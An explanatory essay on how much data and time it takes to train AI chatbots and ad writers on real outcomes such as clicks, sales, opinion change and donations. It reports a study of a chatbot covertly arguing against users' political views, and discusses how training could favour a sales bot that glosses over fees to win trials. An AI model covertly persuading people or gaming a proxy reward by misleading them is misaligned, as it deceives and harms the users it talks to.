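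Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, trained a sales chatbot for the Chinese company Meituan by crediting the final result equally to every reply and adding a separate score for each reply's length, tone and repetitiveness. Because the two scores vary by very different amounts, they rescaled each one separately before combining them, so that the large reward for a sale would not outweigh the small ones. With simulated customers, the chatbot made a sale in 24.44 per cent of conversations, compared with 22.88 per cent for a standard method, and repeated itself far less. Without the separate rescaling it still reached 24.13 per cent, so most of the gain came from something other than the rescaling. The scores for individual replies, much like RELATE's penalties for particular words, concerned manners more than persuasion.

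Real customers can't be copied and questioned, and asking them after every reply whether they feel more open would change the conversation. The reward model in the *Levers* study predicts a person's final opinion, and the change in that prediction from one reply to the next could serve as the reply's credit. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't use it that way, and any error in the prediction would carry over into the credit. A developer could instead test one reply per conversation by choosing a turn, sending one of two replies at random, and recording whether the customer buys. The test would have to detect the effect of that single reply on the sale.

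## How many people does it take to tell two messages apart?

Suppose a sales chatbot sells to 10 per cent of customers, and a better fourth reply would raise that to 11 per cent. A shop that tried each version on 1,000 customers would expect 100 sales from one and 110 from the other. But chance commonly moves the gap between the groups by about 14 sales, so the worse reply would sell more nearly a quarter of the time. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, the shop would need about 15,000 conversations with each version.

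That number comes from a standard formula for n, the number of people who must see each version:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

Δ is the true gap between the two versions. σ² is the variance, the average squared distance between one person's result and the group's average, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability p, the variance is p × (1 − p), or 0.09 when 10 per cent of customers buy. The 2 accounts for chance variation in both groups. A tester who calls a gap real only when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors will wrongly call a gap real 5 per cent of the time if the versions are equally good. Adding 0.84 makes the groups large enough for a real gap of size Δ to exceed that threshold 80 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

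Because of the squares, a gap half as large needs four times as many people, and so does an outcome with twice the standard deviation. Rare outcomes need more people for the same reason. If one version gets a yes from a share p of people and the other's share is higher by a proportion g, the formula becomes roughly 15.7 × (1 − p) / (p × g²). An outcome that happens a tenth as often needs about ten times as many people to detect the same percentage gain.

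### Clicks, purchases, opinions and donations

The table applies the formula to gaps like those in the published experiments. The purchase row assumes that 3 per cent of people who click go on to buy.

| Outcome | What the test compares | Gap | Standard deviation | Needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Ads from two models | 3.1% and 3.3% of views | 17.6 points | 120,000 views |
| Purchases after a click | The same ads | 0.093% and 0.099% of views | 3.1 points | 4.2 million views |
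| Sales value, 5% lift | An ad and no ad | 5% of average sales | 10 times the average | 630,000 people |
| Sales value, 1% lift | An ad and no ad | 1% of average sales | 10 times the average | 16 million people |
| Opinion | A chatbot with and without a reward model | 2.3 points | 20 points | 1,200 conversations |
| Donation from a £1 bonus | An AI and professional canvassers | 14.7 pence | 40 pence | 120 conversations |

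The standard deviation assumed for opinions is on the cautious side. The margins of error in Hackenburg and colleagues' *Levers* study imply a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points after adjusting for each person's starting opinion. At 15 points, the test would need about 670 conversations per version. The donation experiment's margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 43 pence, which would raise the number of conversations needed for donations to about 135 per version.

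Clicks are a popular measure partly because they are fairly common. Lewis and colleagues add that clicks are easy to record and can't happen without an ad. Telling two messages apart takes about 33 times as many views with the purchases in the table as with the clicks, because only one clicker in 33 buys.

The gaps in the table are of different kinds, so donations may not be the easiest outcome to learn from, although they appear to be by a wide margin. The donation row compares an AI with human fundraisers, and the sales rows compare an ad with no ad. The click row compares messages from two versions of one model, which is much closer to what a trainer has to do. A fairer comparison would estimate, for each outcome, how many people it takes to detect that one message has 6.5 per cent more effect than another, which is the size of the gain in the click row.

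Without a reward model, the open models shifted opinions by 7.3 points. Detecting a difference of 6.5 per cent of that effect, about half a point, would take about 28,000 conversations per version. For donations, 6.5 per cent of the AI's 21.3-pence effect is 1.4 pence, which would take about 13,000. Differences in sales value would take far more people to detect. If one ad raises sales by 5 per cent and a better one raises them by 5.3 per cent, a test would need about 150 million people per ad, or most of the population of the United States for the two ads.

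Some messages differ by more than this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots used one of eight persuasion strategies to ask people to sign real petitions. The worst strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points and the best by 23.7. Detecting a gap that large would take at most about 700 conversations per strategy. But these were the extremes of eight deliberately different strategies, and the replies compared in training usually differ much less.

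The opinion test in the table needs a hundredth as many people as the click test, but the gap in cost is smaller because each person spends a quarter of an hour on it for pay. Display ads cost $1 to $5 per thousand views when Lewis and colleagues were writing, so a click test with 120,000 views for each of the two versions would have cost between $240 and $1,200.

These numbers are all minimums, because the formula treats every view or conversation as independent. Ten views of an ad by one person provide less information than one view each by ten people.

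### The advertisers who couldn't tell

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, studied 25 online advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which together cost $2.8 million. A longer 2013 version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, reports the results of each experiment separately. Conditions for measurement were good, because the firms assigned people to the ads at random and the experiments also recorded sales in physical shops, where the retailers made most of their sales. The typical campaign ran for two weeks and reached more than a million people.

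Profitable ads are hard to detect because they need to change spending very little. Lewis and Rao, like Lewis and colleagues, give the example of a successful ad that adds 35 cents to the $7 the average customer spends in two weeks. The ads cost 14 cents per person and the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so an extra 28 cents of sales covers the cost and 35 cents gives an excellent return of 25 per cent. But spending has a standard deviation of $75, since most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot, so the ad accounts for only about five millionths of the variation in what people spend.

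Only 10 of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect the effect of an ad that broke even. Three could reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even, and the typical experiment would have needed nine times as many people to do so. None could reliably distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even. The typical retail experiment would have to be 61 times larger to do that, and the typical experiment on new financial accounts 1,241 times larger, because hardly anyone opens an account in a given month.

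In the example campaign, the difference between a 10 per cent return and no return is 2.8 cents of sales per person. The formula gives about 113 million people per group to detect that difference. Lewis and Rao say that for even finer distinctions, the limits in most cases are the population of the United States and the firm's annual advertising budget.

They found only modest ways to reduce the number of people needed. A firm can use what each customer bought before the campaign to predict some of what they will buy during it, which removed up to 40 per cent of the variance. Removing half would help as much as doubling the number of people, which is still far too little for an experiment that is 61 times too small. Choosing customers who are easier to persuade helps only if the ad's effect is concentrated among them.

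Most of this work is about whether an ad is profitable, not which ad is better. Lewis and Rao address the second question briefly, and say a test can tell two versions of an ad apart only when their performance differs by a very wide margin.

These results may not hold for small firms or new products. A company with few existing customers has fewer ordinary sales to hide an ad's effect, and an ad that pays for itself raises its sales by a much larger percentage. A model that writes ads for a newly launched product could therefore get a clearer signal from sales than one that writes for a department store.

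### Average effects near zero

Political campaigns face a harder version of the problem. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. Their estimate for television and online ads is also zero, though with less evidence. They argue that by election day most voters have heard what they want to hear and rely on party labels for the rest of their decision. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where there are no party labels to follow.

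If a reward measures votes in a general election, it will usually contain almost no information about which wording is more persuasive. Two leaflets that each change nobody's vote have the same true score, so any gap between their measured scores is luck.

The outcomes can still help decide whom to approach. Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters were open to persuasion, then concentrated on those. In one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations compared with targeting by polls, experience and intuition, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). The carmaker's system similarly learned which customers to call. Both relied on a large number of weak results, which did not show what to say.

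Advertising for ordinary products has small effects too. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimated the effect of television ads for 288 brands of packaged goods. On average, 10 per cent more advertising raised sales by about 0.23 per cent, counting later purchases as well as immediate ones. For two thirds of the brands, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero, and for more than 80 per cent, the last dollars spent on advertising in a given week lost money. Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average effect more than six times higher. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that researchers and journals had favoured studies with large effects. Their own estimates rely on accidents in how television stations sell slots, rather than on random assignment. These accidents leave similar places with different amounts of advertising.

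Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 randomised experiments on political ads and found small effects "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver", as their title puts it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a single campaign message usually achieves little. This result and the Swayable archive, in which the better ads were clearly better than the average one, can both be true. If the average ad moves opinion by 0.8 points and a good one by 1.1, the good one is nearly 40 per cent better, but both effects are small. With the 20-point standard deviation from the table, telling them apart with 80 per cent power would take about 70,000 respondents per ad.

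Conversations with an AI have much larger effects than any of these ads, which is why the opinion row in the table lists so few people. But the participants were paid to chat, and they gave their opinions minutes after the last message. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would willingly sustain such demanding political conversations outside a survey.

### Why training can use weaker evidence than a test

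The formula's 80 per cent power and 5 per cent false-alarm rate are standards for a test that has to settle one question. Training involves a very large number of questions, and the answers only have to be right somewhat more often than wrong.

In a click test with the full 120,000 views per version, the better ad almost always gets more clicks. With 12,000 views per version it does so about 81 per cent of the time, and with 1,200, about 61 per cent. A scientist would discard a result that unreliable, but a trainer can use it, because over 100 such tests about 61 small updates towards better ads outweigh 39 away from them.

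Campaigns already benefit from this when they test ads. Each ad in the Swayable archive had a few hundred viewers, far fewer than 70,000, but simulated campaigns that aired whichever ad scored best still won considerably more votes.

Jiang and colleagues describe each view of a Facebook ad as a small piece of human feedback, so thousands of people "rate" every text by clicking or not clicking. With 2,000 views per text, the minimum in AdLlama's data, a text with a true click rate of 3.3 per cent beats one with 3.1 per cent only about 64 per cent of the time. The reward model still learned enough from such pairs to improve the ads.

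This works because the reward model pools results across messages. Suppose that opening with a question raises the click rate from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent for every kind of ad. A single pair would have too few views to show this, but 60 pairs in which only one text opens with a question would have 120,000 views on each side, as many as the formula requires. Real texts differ in many ways at once, so the model needs more pairs than that to learn which difference mattered.

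The *Levers* study depended even more heavily on pooling. Its 56,283 training conversations covered 707 political issues, or about 80 per issue, far too few to show which of two arguments works better on any one issue. The reward model could have improved the chatbots only by learning patterns that apply across issues.

A trainer who shows each text to fewer people therefore needs more pairs, roughly in proportion. If the views per text fall from 2,000 to 100, the better ad wins only about 53 per cent of the time, and the trainer needs about 20 times as many pairs to learn as much. This may be why Alibaba's model barely beat guessing when its training data came from products with at most 100 views. Enough data will average out noise that is as likely to favour one message as the other, but it won't remove bias, such as the errors that arise when ads reach different audiences.

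The reassuring result about noise has two limits. The first is that a trainer who copies only the highest-scoring messages, as in the imitation training of the *Levers* study, collects many that were merely lucky. Lewis and Rao point out that when an experiment that is too small finds a significant effect, its estimate of that effect is usually too large.

The other limit is that a reward model's mistakes stay the same once its training ends. If a phrase did well in the data by chance, the reward model will overrate it every time, which pushes the ad writer toward using it. This is a reason to keep collecting outcomes while the ad writer trains rather than buying one large batch at the start.

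Pooling also requires results that generalize from one campaign to another. Lewis and Rao call this a catch-22. If ads differ greatly in their effects, they are easier to tell apart, but the results of one campaign reveal less about the next. If ads are much alike, a firm can combine its experiments but gains little from choosing between ads. This limits a platform less than a firm that runs a few campaigns a year, because the platform can look for patterns that hold across hundreds of thousands of advertisers. A World Bank blog post on the 25 experiments makes a similar point about companies in general, that experiments spanning many firms can teach things no firm could learn alone.

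### How many outcomes are available

Facebook has plenty of clicks. AdLlama's data contains seven million pairs of texts with at least 2,000 views each, which adds up to billions of views even though the same text can appear in more than one pair. If 60 pairs were enough to learn one effect as small as a rise in the click rate from 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, the data would be enough to learn more than 100,000 such effects. If the model were trained on purchases instead, and 3 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, the same data would be enough for about 3,500. These are upper limits, since real effects overlap and are hard to separate, but they suggest that a large platform could train on purchases even though most advertisers could not.

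Charities have much less data. The canvassers in the donation experiment came from AppcoUK, a British firm that raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. In that time it signed up 22,583 donors, who gave £824,297, or about £36.50 each. If gifts varied as they did in the experiment, a single test would need more than 22,583 conversations to detect an appeal that was 6.5 per cent better. The firm's canvassers must have spoken to many more people than gave, but a trainer would also need records of the refusals and of what the canvasser said each time. Unlike the text of an advertisement, a canvasser's words are lost unless somebody records them.

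American political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. But votes are secret, so a campaign has to survey people afterwards to learn whether a message changed anyone's choice, and most people don't answer surveys.

A developer without customers can pay people to take part in conversations and measure the outcomes. Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments earned about £12 an hour. A chat of 9 to 14 minutes, plus questions before and after, takes perhaps 15 to 20 minutes, or £3 to £4 of pay. Fifty thousand conversations would cost £150,000 to £200,000, before the recruitment company's fee and the cost of running the models. Letting people donate a £1 bonus would add up to £50,000 and measure donations as well as opinions.

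That is a small sum for an AI company, and it would buy about as much data as the *Levers* reward model was trained on. The same 50,000 conversations would be enough for about 20 tests of the 2.3-point gap in the table, but not enough for even one test of a 6.5 per cent improvement. The company could expect a gain like the one in the *Levers* study if it used the money to train a reward model, but it would learn very little by testing finished messages.

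The supply of participants is also a constraint. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for the largest samples that their budget, their schedule and the pool of people on Prolific, the survey platform they used, would allow. They had only 6,923 participants, many of whom took part several times. A developer who needed millions of conversations would soon be paying the same people to take part again and again, and would end up with a model that persuades experienced survey-takers.

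The companies that run popular chatbots have enough people, since hundreds of millions talk to their models every week. But they mostly lack data on outcomes, because very few of those conversations end in a purchase, donation or survey answer that the company can match to what its model wrote.

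## How long does the outcome take to arrive, and does the effect last?

A company that can match a purchase to the words its model wrote still has to wait for the purchase, which slows training. Somebody who clicks an ad for a mattress today may buy it next week, and until then the company has a record of a click but no sale. Other outcomes happen immediately but may not last. A person who supports a policy more strongly after a chat may have drifted back by election day, so rewarding the model for the immediate change can train it towards the wrong goal.

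### No, or not yet?

Much of the research on late purchases builds on a model by Olivier Chapelle, who notes in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) that a conversion can follow an ad by up to a month. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues analysed the records Chapelle had used, from the advertising company Criteo, in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020). They found that about 30 per cent of conversions came within an hour of the click, half after more than a day, and 13 per cent after more than two weeks.

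Counting every click without a purchase as a failure makes new ads look worse than old ones, because people who clicked on them have had less time to buy. But waiting for all the purchases makes the data stale. Yasui and colleagues estimate that it takes at least two weeks to label about 90 per cent of cases correctly, and advertisers often change their campaigns in that time.

Chapelle's model instead estimates two quantities together for each click: p, the chance that it ever leads to a purchase, and λ, the speed at which eventual buyers buy, so that the average wait is 1/λ. It assumes that a buyer who hasn't yet bought is equally likely to do so in any coming hour, however long the wait so far. For a click of age a, that gives

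P(no purchase yet) = (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy but haven't yet. Fitting the model means finding the values of p and λ that make the recorded pattern of purchases and non-purchases as probable as possible.

Suppose 8 per cent of the people who click ad A eventually buy, after an average of one day, and 10 per cent of the people who click ad B eventually buy, after an average of four days.

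| Time since the click | Ad A: share who have bought | Ad B: share who have bought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.1% | 2.2% |
| 3 days | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| 7 days | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| 30 days | 8.0% | 10.0% |

A trainer who counted purchases after only one day would reward the wrong ad. If older clicks had shown that only 22 per cent of B's buyers buy on the first day, the trainer could divide B's first-day purchase rate of 2.2 per cent by 0.22 to recover the true rate of 10 per cent. The model also gives the chance that a person who hasn't bought yet will still do so. Somebody who clicked B a day ago and hasn't bought still has an 8 per cent chance of buying, so it is too early to count them as a non-buyer. After 30 days the chance is below one in 10,000, and the trainer can count them as one.

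A new ad has no older clicks that show how long its buyers take. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, point out that early records alone can't distinguish an ad with few buyers from an ad with slow ones. Their system, built for the video company Kuaishou, therefore estimates the delay from similar clicks, grouped by features such as the industry, the device and the type of conversion. They don't list wording among the features. Leaving it out is sensible when deciding what to bid for an advertising slot, but it would matter when training an ad writer. If one style prompts impulse purchases and another prompts people to think it over, a system that applies the same delay to both will underrate the slower style.

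If the delay is the same for every wording, it does much less harm. Ads that start on the same day are missing the same share of their purchases, so their ranking is still correct on average.

### What newer systems do

Delays vary a good deal with what is for sale. *LDACP* (2024) measures them on Kuaishou from the moment somebody sees the ad. Half of the conversions from ads leading to a web page came within 9 minutes. For live-stream shopping, half came within 50 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than three days. For two advertisers in *MTL-MHOL* (2026), 78 and 87 per cent of conversions came within 20 minutes of the first view. Conversions were slower in a 2020 Criteo dataset described in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), where 58.7 per cent came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period.

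Li and colleagues check each click after one hour. They split the 30-day purchase rate into parts that they can learn separately:

one-hour rate = 30-day rate × share of buyers who buy within an hour

If 2 per cent of people buy within an hour, and 40 per cent of eventual buyers are that quick, the 30-day purchase rate is 5 per cent. The hourly checks train the estimate of the purchase rate on fresh data, while later purchases train only the estimate of the delay between click and purchase. Uneven traffic can distort the delay estimate. If a sale brings in ten times the usual number of clicks on Monday, most of the late purchases on Tuesday will come about a day after the click, and a one-day delay will look more typical than it is. The system corrects for this by calculating how many buyers each past period's clicks should have produced.

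In an eight-day test on 10 per cent of traffic, the method raised conversions by 2.061 per cent and revenue by 1.858 per cent compared with Kuaishou's existing system. Although the reward was available quickly, Li and colleagues waited the full 30 days before counting the results.

Chapelle's model also assumes that a purchase is final. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, list this among its assumptions, along with a purchase probability that stays fixed over time. Online shoppers often return things, so the records may change a second time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, used data from Alibaba's Taobao shopping app to predict purchases that customers keep:

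chance of a kept purchase = chance of buying × (1 − chance of a refund)

Each part of the outcome arrives after its own delay, so recent records can be incomplete. Luo and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between a model that never updated and one that knew every outcome in advance, then tested how much of that gap other methods could close. A model that updated daily, but only on complete and therefore older records, closed 42 per cent of it. Their own method, which learns continuously from incomplete records and corrects for what is missing, closed 81 per cent.

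These systems predict purchases rather than write messages, but such a predictor can serve as a reward model. Wang and colleagues already train Baidu's RELATE this way, so training doesn't have to wait for sales. The delay still limits how often the predictor can learn from real purchases from the new ads. The carmaker's lead-ranking system, which waited 30 days for each update, had time for only about five updates in its 160-day trial.

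### Windows and privacy rules

Platforms also set an attribution window, the period after an ad during which they will credit a purchase to it. In an example on a Google help page, the window is 15 days after a click and 10 days after a view. Credit goes to the last click within its window, or to the last view if there was no click. If someone clicked one ad last week, saw another yesterday and made a purchase today, the ad they clicked would get the credit.

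If someone buys after the window closes, the ad is still permanently recorded as a failure. When people see a ChatGPT ad without clicking, OpenAI counts only purchases they make within one day. If they took as long to buy as the people in Chapelle's data, about half of their purchases would go uncounted, and the undercount would be worst for products people think about for a week. A longer window makes an ad's effect harder to detect. If the whole effect comes in the first week, counting purchases for two weeks adds a second week of unrelated shopping. That roughly doubles the variance, so a test needs about twice as many people.

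Phone makers' privacy rules also add delays. In 2022 Apple introduced version 4 of SKAdNetwork, its system for reporting on ads that lead people to install iPhone apps. An advertising network receives up to three reports per install, covering the first two days, days three to seven, and days eight to 35. The phone holds back the first report for a random one to two days after its period ends, and the later ones for up to six days. The later reports give only a low, medium or high value, and Apple withholds detail when few people installed the app through the same campaign. Because the reports never identify the person, a trainer could use them to compare campaigns with different wording, but not to match a purchase to the conversation that led to it.

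Votes are harder to train on than purchases. Chapelle's method works because some people buy early, which indicates how long the others are likely to take. The ballot is secret, so campaigns learn only the vote totals for each area. American campaigns can look up who voted, so they could train a model to raise turnout, but not to change how people vote. Each election also produces totals only once, and by the next one the candidates and issues are different. What worked in 2018 mostly failed to predict what worked in 2020. Campaigns therefore rely on survey answers, which arrive within minutes, but the opinion change they measure may not last.

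### How fast opinions drift back

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after the first *Levers* experiment. They found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on policy opinions remained.

The longest follow-up comes from experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies answered the same questions again, a median of ten months after their chats. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, but people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, so selective dropout is unlikely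 to explain the AI's remaining lead.

The two follow-ups used different models and issues, but together they suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14 per cent of the effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60 per cent a month would have left about 0.01 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers.

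Some changes in belief last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's political views through conversation. It made them less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. Doubt may last longer than a new conviction, but the studies differ too much to establish that.

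Donations followed a different pattern. Immediately after the chats in the charity experiment, people who had talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who had talked with canvassers. When people from the experiment chose again about four and a half months later, with a new £1 bonus, the AI group gave 1.4 pence more, with a plausible range from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more. This fading matters to a charity that wants regular donors or a campaign that needs an opinion to last until November, but not to a fundraiser who wants one gift, because the charity keeps the money from the first round.

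A trainer who rewarded opinions measured after ten months instead of ten minutes would need far more people. The reward model in the *Levers* study added 2.3 points, which takes about 1,200 conversations per version to detect. If that gain shrank in the same proportion as the AI's effect did, to about 0.34 points, detecting it would take about 55,000 per version. The true number is probably higher, because over ten months people's answers also change for other reasons and some people drop out.

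Nobody has measured whether the gain shrinks in that proportion. The one-month follow-up was part of the first experiment, and the researchers didn't test the reward model until the second. So the 2.3-point gain could have faded faster or slower than the rest of the effect.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People talk to their assistants every day, so repetition might make up for the fading of each conversation's effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a covert version of this idea with 3,160 people. Whenever an economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without saying that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

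The experiment is evidence against the fear that an assistant could quietly shift its users' politics, at least over two months. It is weaker evidence about the effect of repetition, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. A companion that raised the subject itself, or one that people had trusted for years, might be more persuasive.

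An effect this small would also make a very poor training reward. Suppose one covert style moved opinion by 1 point and a better one by 1.5. With the 20-point standard deviation used earlier, telling them apart would take about 25,000 people per style, each talking to the chatbot for eight weeks. The open conversation produces a much larger effect in one sitting, so a developer who trained on measured opinion change would learn mostly about open argument.

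### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists have a method for estimating late effects without waiting for them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into a prediction of the late outcome. An analyst first takes older records that contain both and works out

h(s) = the average late outcome of people whose early measurements were s

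In a new experiment, where only the early measurements exist so far, the analyst calculates h for each person and compares the groups:

estimated late effect = average h in the treated group − average h in the control group

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in California. Using employment rates from the first year and a half, they could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than if they had waited for the full results.

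The method assumes that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, so that two people with the same measurements have the same expected late outcome whichever group they were in. It also assumes that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the new experiment as in the old records.

Suppose a subscription service knows that customers who start a free trial spend £40 on average over the next year, and the others spend £10. A new sales chatbot raises the share who start a trial from 20 to 30 per cent, so the index predicts an extra £3 per customer. If the chatbot got the extra trials by explaining the product better, the prediction may well be right. If it got them by glossing over the fee that follows, the extra customers cancel and spend £10, as they would have anyway, so the true gain is zero. Starting a trial no longer predicts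 the same spending, because the chatbot affected spending in a way that the index doesn't measure.

An ordinary experiment may get away with small violations of this kind. Training is more likely to run into them because it searches for whatever raises the index. Even choosing among existing messages exaggerates the gain. If the true gains and the index's errors both follow bell curves around zero and are unrelated, then on average

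true gain = predicted gain × (variance of true gains) / (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

When the errors vary as much as the true gains, a message that the index rates £4 better than average is really about £2 better. Reinforcement learning then keeps producing new messages that score even higher and are increasingly unlike the ones that produced the old records. Tactics that raise trials without raising spending may have been rare among human salespeople, but the algorithm will make them common if they score well.

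There is a hint of this in Luo and colleagues' refund data. Products bought by a larger share of their visitors generally have lower refund rates, so purchases are a reasonable surrogate for customer satisfaction. But refunds rise again among products with purchase rates above 80 per cent. This pattern concerns products rather than wording and did not result from training, but training pushes messages towards this kind of extreme.

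The evidence is more encouraging for opinions, because those changed by the AI did not fade faster than those changed by humans. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought they might, since the AI persuaded people mainly by giving them many claims quickly, and people formed their opinions with little scrutiny. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did (14 per cent against 5), so it was still ahead after ten months, as it had been after ten minutes. This supports using immediate opinion as a surrogate for lasting opinion when choosing between an AI and a person, but gives weaker support when choosing between two replies from the same AI. Nobody had trained this AI on immediate opinion, and such training would be most likely to break the link between immediate and lasting opinion.

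A developer could check whether the index still predicts the later outcome by surveying a random sample of people again after a month or more and refitting the index to their answers. Each refit has to wait for the outcome to arrive, so a one-month outcome allows about 12 corrections a year and a ten-month outcome only one.

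## Do ratings, clicks, opinions and donations reward the same skill?

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for purchases or pay for follow-up surveys could ask people which message they find more persuasive, as designers of health campaigns often do. Daniel O'Keefe's *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness* (2018) covers 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people judged each message to be and how much it actually persuaded. In 58 per cent of the pairs, the message people judged more persuasive was the one that persuaded more. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

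The raters' 58 per cent is weaker evidence for outcome rewards than it first appears. With 151 pairs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to 66 per cent. AdLlama's reward model did no better, picking winning ads 57 per cent of the time, yet it still improved Meta's ads. Both figures are probably too low, because some recorded winners won by luck. For training, it matters more whether raters' mistakes are random, and so average out, or consistent. If people always overrate polished writing, for example, more ratings will only teach the model to write polished text. The 58 per cent figure doesn't show which kind of mistake raters make.

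Supporters of ratings can point to a 2007 meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. O'Keefe has since objected that this correlation compares people, while choosing between messages requires comparing messages.

| | Ratings from 1 to 7 | Average rating | Opinion change in points | Average change |
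|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Message B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |

For both messages, readers who gave higher ratings changed their minds more, and the correlation across all six readers is 0.45. But message A has the higher average rating and message B changed minds more, so a trainer who rewarded ratings would reward the less persuasive message.

Ratings can also change without a detectable change in opinion. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that could pass their heart rate and pupil size to the model. Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the researchers detected no change in how far it moved their opinions. The study is small, and because the disclosure always came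 at the midpoint, boredom could also have lowered the ratings. The paper also cites experiments on charity chatbots in which a more emotional style changed people's trust in the chatbot without consistently changing their donations.

In the donation experiment with professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their conversation partner on seven persuasion techniques. The AI was told to use only one of them, explaining what a gift achieves, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven. Its biggest lead was on helping people plan when and how to act. The researchers suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A trainer using such ratings would correctly favour the AI over the canvassers, but couldn't tell which technique had raised the money. Ratings of honesty would be even less useful, because in the team's opinion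 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on people's ratings of its messages with a copy trained on the outcomes of those messages. Dalmiere and colleagues trained on measured opinion change but had no version trained on ratings. Meta compared AdLlama with a model that imitated ads.

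*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. It describes a shopping assistant trained once on purchases and once on what customers told it during the chat, such as criticism of a suggestion or a comparison between products. The assistant learned different skills from the two kinds of feedback. Training on purchases brought its recommendations closer to what people bought, while training on the comments made it better at handling complaints and changes of mind. But the comments were not ratings, and the assistant's task was to find suitable products, not to persuade.

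Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, compared a model's judgement with training on clicks. They used randomised headline tests from the American site Upworthy. When they asked a model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines for the same article it would click, it chose the more popular one 53.7 per cent of the time. After training on click records, the same model chose correctly 86.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, managed 72.1 per cent. (Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner, so these figures aren't comparable with AdLlama's 57 per cent.)

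The untrained model preferred headlines with question marks, which got fewer clicks. A headline writer trained with its judgements as the reward would have learned to ask questions and lost readers. But Jung and An didn't ask any readers for their preferences, so the result provides little evidence about ratings from people.

Alibaba's title writer offers a similar hint. Chen and colleagues' model beat the merchants' titles on 41.0 per cent of products when it was only prompted, and on 60.2 per cent after it was trained on clicks. The prompted model had probably had the usual training on human ratings, but those would have been for helpful answers, not shopping titles.

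It is therefore unknown how much of the gain in these systems comes from training on outcomes and how much from training on the task at all. Ratings are cheaper and less noisy than sales, so a model trained on a million good ratings might sell more than one trained on the few purchases that could be collected for the same money. To find out, a developer could run 50,000 conversations, record the rating, opinion change and donation from each, train a separate copy of the model on each measure, and test every copy on all three.

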